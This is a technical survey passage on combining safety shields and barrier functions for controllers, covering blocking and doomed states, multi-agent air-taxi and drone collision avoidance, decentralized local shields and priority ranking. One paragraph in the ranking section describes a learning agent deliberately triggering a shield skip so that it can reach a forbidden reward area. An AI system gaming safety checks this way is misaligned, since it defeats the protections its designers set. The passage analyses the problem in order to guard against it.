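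In one example, a system must respond to each request three to four time units after receiving it. For maintenance, it must also turn off five time units after a repair signal and stay off for three units, during which it cannot respond. Each requirement is consistent on its own. But if a repair signal arrives at time 0 and a request at time 3, the response is due at time 6 or 7, and the system must be off at times 5, 6 and 7. Neither requirement is violated until time 7, but a violation is unavoidable from time 3.

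Jéron and colleagues resolve the conflict by adding a third requirement, that no request arrives during maintenance. The first two are still inconsistent as a pair, but all three together are consistent because the new one rules out the trace that led to the conflict. Similarly, if a third shield keeps the cart off the ramp, the first two shields still conflict at the fork, but the cart never gets there. Testing shields in pairs can therefore report a conflict that a third shield prevents, and it can also miss a conflict that arises only among three.

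Jéron and colleagues use this observation to avoid building the full combination at the start. Their algorithm looks for a conflict between two requirements and checks any resulting trace against all the others. If the trace breaks none of them, the conflict is real for the whole set. If it breaks one, the algorithm adds that requirement to the pair and searches again. The method can therefore find a conflict among many requirements while examining only a few at a time. But if designers cap the group size to save time, a search that finds nothing does not prove that the whole set is consistent.

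This kind of consistency requires only that a good continuation exist, so against an adversary it has the same weakness as mutual safety-closure. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for traces in the full game. When no shield can satisfy a specification, the method looks for a short sequence of environment moves that shows why. It writes out the specification for a fixed number of steps and uses a solver to check whether there are inputs $x_0, x_1, \dots$ such that every choice of outputs $y_0, y_1, \dots$ breaks some requirement.

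One of their examples again uses whole numbers. If an input is below 2, the next output must be greater than 1. If an input is 2 or more, the current output must be smaller than the input. A one-step search finds nothing. With two steps, the solver returns the inputs 1 and 2, because the second output would have to be a whole number greater than 1 and less than 2. This explanation is much easier to read than a complete strategy for the environment.

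Sometimes no fixed sequence of inputs defeats every controller, and the environment has to react to what the controller does. The solver must then find a rule for choosing each input based on the earlier outputs. This search is harder, but it is complete: if no shield can satisfy a safety specification, some finite number of steps is enough to find an explanation.

The explanation may show that the fault lies in the model of the environment. Rodríguez and colleagues describe a drone that has to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. If a fixed sequence of gusts always causes a collision, the assumed wind is too strong for any controller. In another explanation, the wind pushes the drone one way and, after the drone has recovered, pushes it hard in the opposite direction. Designers who consider such sudden reversals unrealistic can exclude them from the model, and a shield may then exist.

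### The cost of the search

Rodríguez and colleagues timed these searches on eight industrial specifications, each in two versions. The faster of their two methods took between 8 and 14 seconds, plus a few seconds of preparation, to search for a fixed sequence of 100 inputs. When the environment could react to the controller, a search over only 10 steps took between six minutes and an hour and a half. Over 20 steps, half of the searches gave no result. Real specifications can need many more steps. For example, if one requirement has a deadline of 0.2 seconds and another has a deadline of 20 seconds, the search has to cover 100 steps.

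Searching forwards through the states has a different cost. The number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of shields, and theory suggests that no clever algorithm will always avoid this. Masopust (2017), in *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control*, analyses a closely related problem from supervisory control. Given several components that can each always complete their tasks, the problem is to decide whether the combined system can also always complete them. (A system that moves forever without finishing anything fails this test, so it covers gridlock as well as blocking.)

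In general, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the input. Researchers do not expect a fast general algorithm to exist. For a fixed number of components, an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time, but even three components with a thousand states each can have a billion combined states. The problem is still NP-complete when the components share only one event, such as the tick of a clock, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely in that case too.

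Practical systems are often easier to check than the worst case. Masopust cites work in which ordinary computers checked several practical systems with 100 million states by going through the states one by one. Designers can therefore often run an exhaustive search on shields of moderate size before deployment, even if they could not run one at every step of operation.

Designers can also avoid the search by restricting how the properties interact. If one shield limits only a car's steering and another only its acceleration, any allowed steering angle can be combined with any allowed acceleration. No state is then blocking, and if the shields are maximally permissive, no state is doomed either. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) proves a related result for supervisors that switch off events in a machine. One of its conditions on the model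 is that no two requirements restrict the same event. If all the conditions hold, designers can compute one supervisor per requirement and combine them without a further check. Many natural sets of requirements break this condition, including the two on the cart, which both restrict which way it turns.

For objectives that include liveness, designers can compare strategy templates. A template describes many winning strategies by listing the moves that the controller must never make, those it may make only finitely often, and groups of moves that it must keep using. The method in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* computes a template for each objective and checks whether the templates conflict, for example because one prohibits a move that another requires again and again. If there is no conflict, any strategy that follows all the templates satisfies all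 the objectives. Otherwise, designers have to compute a new template from scratch, according to *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024), although for safety games there are ways to recompute that take less computation.

### Checking shields over continuous states

A robot that measures distances and speeds has infinitely many possible states, so a program cannot check them one by one. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case. The paper calls a shield proper if it can always produce an action that satisfies all its requirements, and describes how to check this before the robot starts to move.

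In the simplest case, each requirement $\varphi_i(s,a)$ is a formula that relates the robot's current state $s$ to its action $a$. It might, for instance, forbid a right turn when a sensor detects an obstacle close by on the right. The shield can always answer if

$$\text{for every state } s \text{ there is an action } a \text{ such that } \varphi_1(s,a), \dots, \varphi_n(s,a) \text{ all hold.}$$

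A solver can decide this for infinitely many states at once by reasoning about the formulas. That isn't enough for requirements that depend on the past, such as a ban on driving in loops, because an action that is acceptable now may leave no acceptable action later. Kim and colleagues therefore prove that designers can also run the check for shields with memory.

The check can reveal problems that trial runs miss. A shield may find an action at every step of a long series of tests only because the robot never encountered a state in which no action meets all the requirements. But the check covers every state that the formulas describe, including combinations of sensor readings that no real room would produce, so a shield that fails it may still be safe to use. If a shield passes, it will always have an action to offer, wherever the robot starts, as long as the formulas describe the robot correctly.

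## Conflicts among the shields of several agents

When several vehicles share a space, designers usually state one safety property for each pair: the two must stay a minimum distance apart. A shield for one pair is small enough to compute, but a manoeuvre that separates one pair can push another pair together. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, demonstrate this with three air taxis, small passenger aircraft that cannot stop in mid-air. They start as follows:

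| Aircraft | East (km) | North (km) | Direction of flight | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | east | 110 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 30° west of south | 110 |
| 3 | 1.7 | −0.6 | west | 60 |

If all three held their course and speed, aircraft 2 and 3 would pass about 50 metres apart after 18 seconds. The minimum separations that Choi and colleagues consider for air taxis range from 152 to 671 metres, so these two have to manoeuvre. They can do so only slowly, because an air taxi turns by at most 6° a second and needs ten seconds of full braking to slow from 57 to 47 metres per second.

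When only aircraft 1 and 2 are flying, a filter that corrects their actions keeps them apart, and both reach their goals. When aircraft 3 joins, each pair still starts in a state from which those two could avoid each other. All three take evasive action, but they come closer than the minimum separation.

The pairwise analysis shows only that each pair of aircraft has manoeuvres that keep the two apart. It may rely on aircraft 1 turning left to avoid aircraft 2 and turning right to avoid aircraft 3. For all three to be safe, each aircraft needs a single manoeuvre that keeps it clear of both others.

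### Leaky corners

These pairwise results come from reachability analysis, which is roughly the continuous-motion equivalent of solving a safety game on a graph. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that the computation works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state that can lead to them despite the best possible control. The remaining states form the safe set, which corresponds to the winning region of a safety game.

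For two cooperating aircraft $i$ and $j$, let $s_{ij}$ describe their relative position and heading and their two speeds. Choi and colleagues compute the closest distance the two will ever reach if both fly as well as possible:

$$V(s_{ij}) = \max_{a_i,\,a_j}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \text{dist}_{ij}(t).$$

The pair can stay safe exactly when $V(s_{ij})$ is at least the minimum separation $r_{\text{safety}}$.

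A leaky corner is a region inside all the pairwise safe sets but outside the safe set for all the aircraft together. Its states are the continuous counterpart of doomed states. An aircraft at the edge of one safe set can stay inside by making the manoeuvre that edge requires, but at a corner, where two edges meet, the two may require different manoeuvres.

Computing the safe set for all three aircraft directly would remove the problem, but it takes too much computation. The standard method divides the state space into a grid. A pair of air taxis needs five variables, and Choi and colleagues computed $V$ within an hour on a graphics processor. Three air taxis need nine variables, so with 50 grid points per variable, the grid would be 6.25 million times larger and an hour of computation would become about 700 years. According to the paper, finding the leaky corners without repeating the whole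 analysis is still an open problem.

Some special cases are easier. Bansal and colleagues describe a method that guarantees safety for three vehicles by solving an optimization problem on top of the pairwise results, with little extra computation. Collision-avoidance systems on board airliners are designed on the assumption that a conflict never involves more than two aircraft, which traffic planning normally ensures.

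### Barrier constraints with no common solution

Many robots use control barrier functions as shields. A barrier function $B(s)$ is zero on the boundary of the safe set and positive inside it. The filter accepts an action $a$ only if

$$\nabla B(s) \cdot f(s,a) + \gamma B(s) \ge 0,$$

where $f(s,a)$ describes how the state changes under the action and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The first term is the rate at which $B$ changes. Deep inside the safe set, the constraint lets $B$ fall quickly, but at the boundary it does not let $B$ fall at all. Choi and colleagues use $V(s_{ij}) - r_{\text{safety}}$ as the barrier function for each pair.

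Each constraint defines a set of allowed actions, and these sets may have no action in common. *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives the example of an agent with limited acceleration moving towards two nearby obstacles. Each barrier function classifies the agent's state as safe, but no available acceleration is safe with respect to both obstacles. In finite games, this is called a blocking state.

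For many vehicles the constraints are linear in the action $u$, so that constraint $i$ has the form $c_i + d_i \cdot u \ge 0$, where $c_i$ and $d_i$ depend on the current state. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) calls such constraints compatible if one action satisfies them all, and gives an exact test. They are compatible if and only if, for all weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$,

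$$\sum_i \lambda_i d_i = 0 \quad \text{implies} \quad \sum_i \lambda_i c_i \ge 0.$$

Suppose one constraint requires a rightward acceleration $u$ of at least 1, so $u - 1 \ge 0$, and another forbids any rightward acceleration, so $-u \ge 0$. Adding the two inequalities gives $-1 \ge 0$, which is false, so no action can satisfy both. Whenever linear constraints have no common solution, some weighted sum of them gives a false inequality like this one.

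Pairwise checks can miss a conflict here too. If actions have two components, such as acceleration east and acceleration north, each linear constraint allows the actions on one side of a straight line. Three such regions can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point. Checking every three constraints together is enough, because Helly's theorem states that a finite collection of convex sets in the plane has a common point if every three of them do. Designers can include the vehicle's own acceleration limits as one of the sets.

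Constraints that are compatible in principle may still require more than the motors can deliver. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) therefore treats motor limits separately from conflicts among the constraints. It also shows that such conflicts become more likely as the number of drones grows, particularly when the drones fly close together.

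Designing the barrier functions together can prevent such conflicts. *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* adjusts them so that full acceleration in a single direction satisfies every active constraint. Each function then depends on all the others, so a designer who adds an obstacle must revisit the existing functions. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) instead merges several constraints into one function and proves that the states without a solution form a set of zero volume.

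### Allowing only one close neighbour

Choi and colleagues identify a set of states in which an aircraft never has to satisfy two neighbours at once. This set is smaller than the safe set for three aircraft, which they do not compute. To identify the smaller set, they use a second value, $V_{\text{worst}}$, computed like $V$ but assuming that the neighbour does all it can to reduce the distance. If $V_{\text{worst}}(s_{ij})$ is below the minimum separation, the neighbour is inside the worst-case unsafe zone, where the two aircraft may need to cooperate to stay apart.

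The situation around aircraft $i$ is conflict-free if it meets two conditions:

- $V(s_{ij}) \ge r_{\text{safety}}$ for every neighbour $j$
- $V_{\text{worst}}(s_{ij}) < r_{\text{safety}}$ for at most one neighbour $j$

The first condition means that aircraft $i$ and its one close neighbour can coordinate to avoid each other. Every other neighbour is far enough away to keep clear of aircraft $i$ without its cooperation, so aircraft $i$ only has to avoid the close neighbour.

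The proof has a gap at this last step. The paper defines $V_{\text{worst}}$ with aircraft $i$ avoiding a hostile neighbour, but the argument needs the neighbour to avoid aircraft $i$, whatever aircraft $i$ does. This makes no difference for identical drones that can accelerate equally well in opposite directions, but it can for air taxis. A fast aircraft may easily escape a slow one behind it, while a slow aircraft may be unable to escape a fast one.

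A simpler condition based on distance closes the gap if all the aircraft are of the same type. The conflict range is the smallest distance beyond which no neighbour can be in the worst-case unsafe zone:

$$r_{\text{conflict}} = \min\{\, r : V_{\text{worst}}(s_{ij}) \ge r_{\text{safety}} \text{ whenever } \text{dist}(s_{ij}) \ge r \,\}.$$

This definition covers every combination of headings and speeds, so it holds no matter which aircraft avoids the other. The conflict range is 1 metre for small drones that must stay half a metre apart, and 1.4 kilometres for air taxis that must stay 671 metres apart. An aircraft must observe its neighbours from beyond this range, or it will detect a second close neighbour too late.

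Choi and colleagues point out that the result protects only aircraft $i$. Two neighbours that both steer clear of it may still hit each other. In the example of the three air taxis, aircraft 3 starts 1.43 kilometres from aircraft 1, just outside even the largest conflict range. Aircraft 1 therefore has at most one close neighbour, and a check from its position alone would raise no alarm. With the largest range, however, aircraft 2 has two close neighbours, at distances of 1.33 and 0.9 kilometres.

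In flight, each aircraft evaluates the barrier function for every neighbour it observes and selects the neighbour with the smallest value, which is the most urgent. The filter then looks for the pair of actions closest to those the two aircraft proposed, subject to the barrier constraint between them. Each aircraft carries out its own action from the pair.

Because the filter has only one constraint to satisfy at each step, it avoids constraints with no common solution, but it ignores all the other neighbours for that step. It also depends on the selected neighbour to carry out the other half of the avoidance manoeuvre, which that neighbour may not do if it is avoiding a third aircraft.

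The method therefore also trains the aircraft to stay out of crowded situations. During training, an aircraft with two or more neighbours inside the conflict range loses reward according to

$$C = \sum_{j:\ \text{dist}_{ij} < r_{\text{conflict}}} (r_{\text{conflict}} - \text{dist}_{ij}) \cdot \max(0,\ -p_{ij} \cdot v_{ij}),$$

where $p_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$ are the neighbour's relative position and velocity. The second factor is positive only when the neighbour is getting closer. An aircraft with a single close neighbour pays nothing, since the filter can handle one. For the first half of training, the aircraft fly without the filter or the penalty, so that they learn the task before safety restricts their exploration. The required separation then grows gradually to its full value.

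### Tests with drones and air taxis

Choi and colleagues compared their method with two others in a flat simulated world. One, DG-PPO, learns its barrier functions from experience, without a model of the drones. The other uses exponential barrier functions, a standard hand-designed type that ignores limits on acceleration. All three methods were trained with four drones and tested with either four or eight, with 25 runs each. In the eight-drone test, the starting positions and goals lay along two parallel lines in random order.

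| Method | Goals reached, 4 drones | Too close, 4 drones | Goals reached, 8 drones | Too close, 8 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DG-PPO | 96% | 0.04% | 100% | 9.1% |
| Exponential barrier functions | 100% | 0% | 93% | 8.8% |
| Layered method | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

"Too close" is the percentage of recorded moments at which drones were closer than the minimum separation. The layered method was the only one that stayed safe when the number of drones doubled. However, it had an exact model that DG-PPO lacked, and it accounted for limits that the exponential barrier functions did not, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of its advantage came from handling conflicts.

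A test with six drones, all using the same filter, isolates the effect of the training penalty better. With the new penalty, several drones were inside the conflict range in 15.1% of recorded moments, down from 16.9% without it, and the average number of waypoints reached rose from 2.33 to 2.42 out of three. A harsher penalty, applied whenever the filter changed an action, lowered the conflict figure to 6.9%, but the drones then reached only 1.74 waypoints on average.

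In the hardware test, three palm-sized Crazyflie drones had to pass through two shared waypoints before landing. They finished in 12.95 seconds with the layered method and 25.29 seconds with a policy that was trained without the filter but flown with it. The second run took longer because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were using, and that drone had to make a second approach. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the test did not cover errors in the drones' own sensors.

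The air-taxi simulations used estimates of peak demand in the San Francisco Bay Area. In one scenario, eight aircraft from different routes merged into a single corridor. In the other, sixteen aircraft flew along two corridors that crossed. The required separation was 457 metres, and each entry is based on 25 runs:

| Scenario and training | Travel time (s) | Too close | Several neighbours in conflict range |
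|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, no filter or penalty | 675.6 | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merging, filter only | 617.9 | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging, filter and penalty | 450.5 | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing, no filter or penalty | 987.4 | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing, filter only | 780.5 | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Crossing, filter and penalty | 660.8 | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The full method gave the shortest travel times and the fewest violations in both scenarios. At the crossing, though, its violation rate was almost the same as that of aircraft trained without safety measures, and training with the filter alone more than doubled the rate. In the merging scenario, the aircraft trained without safety measures had the fewest conflicts but took the longest to arrive.

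No method eliminated the violations. This fits Choi and colleagues' own statement that their formal guarantees cover pairs of aircraft but not encounters among three or more. The drones in these tests could usually escape danger by braking, which an air taxi cannot do.

### Cars that rely on the car behind

The aircraft filter chooses actions for both members of a pair, so each aircraft needs to know what the other proposes to do. Agents that cannot communicate need shields that rely only on each agent's own observations. For some of them, no such shield exists unless the designer adds an assumption about the other agents.

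Brorholt and colleagues study one example, a column of cars. Every second, each car except the leader chooses to accelerate, brake or hold its speed. Its gap to the car in front must stay above zero and below 200 metres. If two cars collide, both stop and no longer respond to commands.

The rear car has a local shield that keeps its gap safe whatever the car in front does. The second car from the rear has no such shield, because it cannot prevent the rear car from running into it. After such a crash the second car stands still, and the car in front may then reverse into it. Since this could happen from any state, the second car's winning region is empty. Letting it observe the gap behind would not help, because it still could not control the rear car. The same holds for every car further forward, so the problem appears here when the designer computes the shields, before any car reaches a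 blocking state.

Brorholt and colleagues solve this by letting each car assume, much as human drivers do, that the car behind will not hit it. The rear car's shield guarantees this for the car ahead, whose shield can then guarantee it for the next, and so on up the column.

The order of these guarantees is essential because if two cars were each guaranteed to be safe only if the other was, both could be unsafe without violating either guarantee. In the column, the designer starts with a car whose guarantee requires no assumptions, and every later assumption relies on a guarantee already established.

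These shields can always be combined, because each one restricts only its own car's acceleration. The combined shields therefore keep the whole column safe.

Separate shields take far less time to compute than a joint shield. For three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a joint shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum gap from 200 metres to 50, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, a single car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars in a column of ten could use a copy of it.

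The guarantee depends on every car having its shield. If a car without one joined the column, the car ahead of it would be relying on an assumption that nothing enforced. Designers also have to find suitable assumptions themselves. The one for the column is obvious, but Brorholt and colleagues call finding such properties in general "an art" and leave automating it to future work.

### Splitting a joint shield

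Melcer and colleagues first compute a joint shield, which allows certain combinations of the agents' actions, and then split it into local shields that need no communication. Every combination of actions that the local shields allow must be safe, and each agent must be able to track the shield's internal state without seeing the others' actions.

Suppose two robots stand on opposite sides of an empty cell, and each can wait or enter it. The joint shield allows every combination except the one in which both enter. The algorithm splits it as follows:

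1. It picks one safe combination, say that both robots wait, and allows only these two actions.
2. It considers letting the first robot enter. The second robot can only wait, so the new combination is safe and the algorithm adds the action.
3. It considers letting the second robot enter. Since the first robot may now enter too, they could collide, and the algorithm rejects the action.

The first robot may now wait or enter, and the second must wait, so the first effectively has the right of way. In a larger problem, the algorithm checks every action of every agent in this way, against all combinations of actions that the other agents' current sets permit. The result depends on the initial combination and on the order in which the algorithm considers the agents.

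The second condition matters when a shield has memory. Melcer and colleagues describe agents that each control a water valve and can see the flow through the other valves but not their settings. A valve with no flow may be closed, or it may be open and dry by chance. An agent that cannot tell the difference may not know what state the joint shield is in. The algorithm therefore also rejects any action that would make the next state ambiguous.

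The local shields always allow at least one combination of actions, because the algorithm starts with one and never removes it. They are as permissive as possible if the joint shield already satisfies both conditions. Otherwise they may forbid safe combinations. In tests with two agents moving on a grid, each with five actions, the joint shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 combinations, and the local shields allowed 22.07.

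That loss looks small partly because the average includes many states where the agents are far apart and almost anything is safe. The local shields forbid about 70% more combinations, 2.93 on average instead of 1.70. The agents still learned well. On four maps, with both fixed and random starting positions, agents with one type of shield didn't consistently earn more reward than agents with the other. No shielded agent caused a collision in testing, whereas unshielded agents caused up to 12.3 violations per 100 episodes.

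Splitting a shield removes the need for communication, but designers still have to compute the joint shield first. Even for two agents on a grid, the synthesis tool produced 71,130 states before the researchers removed duplicates and unreachable states. Synthesis took about five minutes, and splitting took less than 30 seconds.

In the later paper *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis learn the local shields from experience, without the joint shield. They train a neural network to score each agent's actions, then divide the scores by the highest one. The best action therefore always scores 1, above the threshold of 0.5, so no agent's set of allowed actions is ever empty. The method assumes that every state has some safe combination of actions. Where none exists, the learned shields would still allow actions, and an operator would lose the warning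 that an empty set provides.

### What separate permissions can rule out

The right of way in the robot example can reduce the team's reward. If the team does better when the second robot enters first, the local shields have excluded the best combination of actions, even though the joint shield allowed it.

Shields that assume nothing about the other agents rule out more safe combinations of actions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* analyses the same pattern of two agents with two actions each, where only one of the four combinations is unsafe. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, neither robot may enter the cell. Both must wait, and the team loses the two safe combinations in which one of them makes progress. If the second robot commits to waiting, the first can safely enter.

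In a larger example, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. With separate permissions, the runner's shield must account for the possibility that a teammate steps off a plate at any moment, so it keeps the runner out of both doorways and away from the goal. Once the other two commit to staying on their plates, the runner can cross safely. In three of the paper's six test environments, including this one, no separate shields existed for the chosen safety property.

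### Agents that see only part of the world

Local shields can also conflict because agents do not know exactly where the others are. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) study agents on a grid, where no two agents may ever occupy the same cell. Each agent sees only the cells within a certain distance and the rough direction of its target, and cannot communicate.

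Each local shield tracks every situation consistent with what its agent has observed, and allows an action only if that action is acceptable in all of them. When no action qualifies, Yang and Yoshida call the result a shield failure. A shield failure resembles a blocking state, except that the conflict is between situations the agent cannot tell apart, as with the agent whose only safe move was west in one region and east in the other.

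They tested their most permissive shield on a grid of 16 cells, nine of them blocked by obstacles. The agents chose at random among the allowed actions:

| Agents | Viewing distance (cells) | Shield failure | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Seeing one cell further eliminated failures for two agents and nearly eliminated them for three. The setting was extreme, because three agents shared only seven free cells. Without shields, 72.7% of runs with two agents and 96.9% of runs with three ended in a collision.

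None of the shielded runs had a collision, but with three agents and a viewing distance of one cell, the shield had no safe action to offer in two runs out of five. A real vehicle would still have to act in that situation, so the collision count is only meaningful alongside the failure rate.

A more cautious shield never failed in these tests, because it mostly made the agents stay where they were, which led to gridlock. With two agents, both reached their targets in about 5% of runs, and with three, all reached them in less than 1%, whatever the viewing distance.

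Agreeing on a plan in advance can make up for limited visibility. In another example, two agents have to pass each other on a small grid, and each sees only its own cell. Yang and Yoshida specify a sequence of three safe positions for the pair, starting from a known arrangement. Each agent's shield can then follow the sequence by counting steps, and a model checker confirmed that the probabilities of collision and shield failure are both zero.

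## Ranking the shields by priority

A vehicle in motion has to do something in a blocking state, even if every action puts some property at risk. Designers can decide in advance which property to give up by ranking the shields. In each state $s$, the combined shield then works down the ranking from the most important shield, $\sigma_1$, to the least important, $\sigma_n$:

1. Start with $A = \sigma_1(s)$.
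2. For $i = 2, \dots, n$ in turn, compute $A \cap \sigma_i(s)$. If this set contains an action, it becomes the new $A$. If it is empty, leave $A$ as it is and skip shield $i$.
3. Let the agent choose any action in $A$.

*Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (2025) applies the same kind of prioritized intersection in a real-time controller, for systems with safety, efficiency and durability limits.

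For the three shields that each forbid a different one of three actions, the rule starts with the first shield's allowed set, $\{a, b\}$, narrows it to $\{b\}$ with the second, and skips the third, which allows only $a$ and $c$. If the third shield ranked highest and the first came next, the rule would leave only $a$ and skip the second.

The ranking has no effect when all the shields allow some common action. That action survives every intersection, so the rule skips no shield and returns the plain intersection. When no action is allowed by all of them, a higher shield outweighs any number of lower ones. If the top shield allows $a$ and $b$, the second allows only $a$, and ten more allow only $b$, the rule chooses $a$ and skips all ten.

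### What the ranking guarantees

The top property holds forever if the agent starts in $W_1$. In every state of $W_1$, $\sigma_1$ allows at least one action, and the later steps of the rule only replace $A$ with a nonempty subset of it. The agent therefore chooses an action that $\sigma_1$ allows. All possible successors of that action lie in $W_1$, so the same argument applies in every later state.

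The ranking protects a lower-priority property $i$ only until the rule first skips shield $i$. At that point the state is still in $W_i$, so the agent has not yet violated the property. But if the shield is maximally permissive, every action left in $A$ has a possible successor outside $W_i$, from which the environment can force a violation.

*Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) proves a similar result for teams of robots with barrier constraints. Under the paper's assumptions, a team can break a constraint only after some robot has faced constraints it could not satisfy together. An operator who logs every skip will likewise have a record from before the first violation.

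If the first $k$ shields have no blocking state among themselves, the rule never skips any of them, whatever the lower shields allow, so all $k$ properties hold forever. Designers can therefore check a small group of essential shields together and add less important ones at lower priority without repeating the check.

### What a skipped shield should do

Once the state has left $W_i$, shield $i$ has no safe action to allow. The simplest solution is to treat its allowed set as empty, so that the rule keeps skipping it until the state returns to $W_i$. For example, a drone that has left its fence can fly back in. In the meantime, the software has to keep tracking the shield's state, including any memory of past events, so that it can detect when to start applying the shield again.

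A skipped shield can still help to delay the violation. The later the computation of $W_i$ removes a state, the longer the controller can hold off a violation from there. Write $r_i(s)$ for the round that removes state $s$, with $0$ for states that already violate the property and $\infty$ for states in $W_i$. The shield can then keep the actions whose worst possible successor has the highest number:

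$$A' = \arg\max_{a \in A}\ \min_{s' \in T(s,a)} r_i(s').$$

This set always contains an action. The extra steps may give the wind time to change or an operator time to intervene. However, if the shield narrows $A$ at its own place in the ranking, it may remove the only action that would have satisfied a lower shield. This puts the lower property at risk only to delay a violation that may happen anyway. Designers can avoid this by processing all the shields first and applying these preferences afterwards.

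Delay is not the only way to limit the damage. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025) considers a robot working close to a person. The constraint that protects the head is strict, but the one that protects the hand includes a variable $\delta \ge 0$ that measures how far the robot may violate it. The controller then minimizes

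$$\|\dot q - \dot q_{\text{perf}}\|^2 + \beta \delta^2,$$

where $\dot q$ is the robot's joint velocity and $\dot q_{\text{perf}}$ is the velocity that would suit its task best. If $\beta$ is large, $\delta$ stays close to zero unless the two constraints conflict. If $\beta$ is too small, the robot may endanger the hand just to work faster, even when it could have protected both.

Adjusting the skipped constraint until it has a solution again is less useful. In *On the Degree of Safety* (2026), a vehicle must stay between two boundaries, and its filter reaches a point where no action meets the constraints. Doubling a parameter that governs how early the filter brakes makes the constraints solvable again, but only temporarily. If the vehicle can no longer avoid the boundary, reformulating the constraint for that boundary will not prevent a crossing.

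### Ranking at the fork

Suppose the warehouse ranks the cart's shield for the left bay, where people work, above its shield for the right bay, where the floor is wet. At the fork, the first shield allows only "turn right". The second allows only "turn left", which conflicts with the first, so the rule skips the second shield. The cart turns right into the wet bay and stays there. It no longer gets stuck, and it still satisfies the more important property.

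But the cart could have satisfied both properties by waiting in the hall. The ranking did not stop it from entering the ramp because both shields allow that action, and the ranking applies only when they disagree. Doomed states therefore remain even after ranking removes the blocking ones.

A third shield can make this worse. Suppose the lowest-ranked property forbids waiting in the hall for more than a minute, so that the cart doesn't obstruct it. After a minute, its shield allows only "enter ramp". The other two shields also allow that, so the cart drives to the fork, where it violates the second property. The lowest-ranked property has overridden the second because the two never conflicted in a single state.

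A learning agent can also exploit the skips. If the reward is in the wet bay, that bay's shield alone would block the cart, but with the ranking, the agent can learn to get that shield skipped by driving up the ramp. Designers can discourage this by subtracting reward for every skip, but as with crashes, a penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid them.

Ranking restrictive shields also causes unnecessary losses. If the fork has a third exit straight ahead into the yard, but each shield stores only one safe turn, the ranking still sends the cart into the wet bay, even though driving straight would have kept both properties. Designers should therefore rank maximally permissive shields where they can compute them.

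### Putting the most urgent shield first

A fixed order can put a distant danger ahead of an immediate one. If a drone's battery shield ranks above its collision shield, the drone may accept a collision now to avoid running out of power in an hour. Many systems therefore rank threats by urgency. For example, Choi and colleagues' filter selects the most urgent neighbour.

*Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (2025) ranks constraints by priority when they conflict. The filter strictly enforces the constraint for a neighbour that is approaching fast and relaxes the one for a neighbour far away. This is sensible if the distant threat may disappear by itself, but in a hostile environment it can lose the guarantee for every property.

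For example, two water tanks share one pump. Neither tank may ever hold more than 10 litres, and each gains one litre per step unless the pump's hose is in it. Moving the hose takes one step, during which both levels rise. Tank A holds 10 litres, tank B holds 9, and the hose is in tank A.

Tank A's shield allows only leaving the hose where it is, because moving it would raise the level to 11. Tank B's shield allows only moving it now, because a step later it would be too late. With a fixed order, the tank that ranks first never exceeds its limit. Suppose instead that the fuller tank ranks first, and that the hose stays where it is when the levels are equal:

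| Step | Hose in | Tank A (litres) | Tank B (litres) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 10 | 9 | stay |
| 1 | A | 10 | 10 | stay |
| 2 | A | 10 | 11 | move to B |
| 3 | B | 11 | 12 | stay |
| 4 | B | 12 | 12 | stay |
| 5 | B | 13 | 12 | move to A |

Both tanks exceed their limits by step 3, and the pump then keeps switching between them while both levels rise. The mistake occurs at step 2, when the rule puts tank B first even though tank B has already exceeded its limit and tank A's shield could still have protected tank A forever.

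One improvement is to let a shield take first place only if the current state is in its winning region. Every possible next state is then in the winning region of whichever shield came first, so at each step at least one property is still safe. In the example, tank A's shield would keep first place and the tank would stay at 10 litres.

The shields may keep a different property each time, though. For example, the drone that another drone pushes to its fence may leave the fenced area to keep its distance, return later, and then let the other drone come too close because the fence now ranks first. Over the whole flight, it has broken both properties. To guarantee that a particular property always holds, designers have to keep its shield first and let urgency decide only the order of the others.

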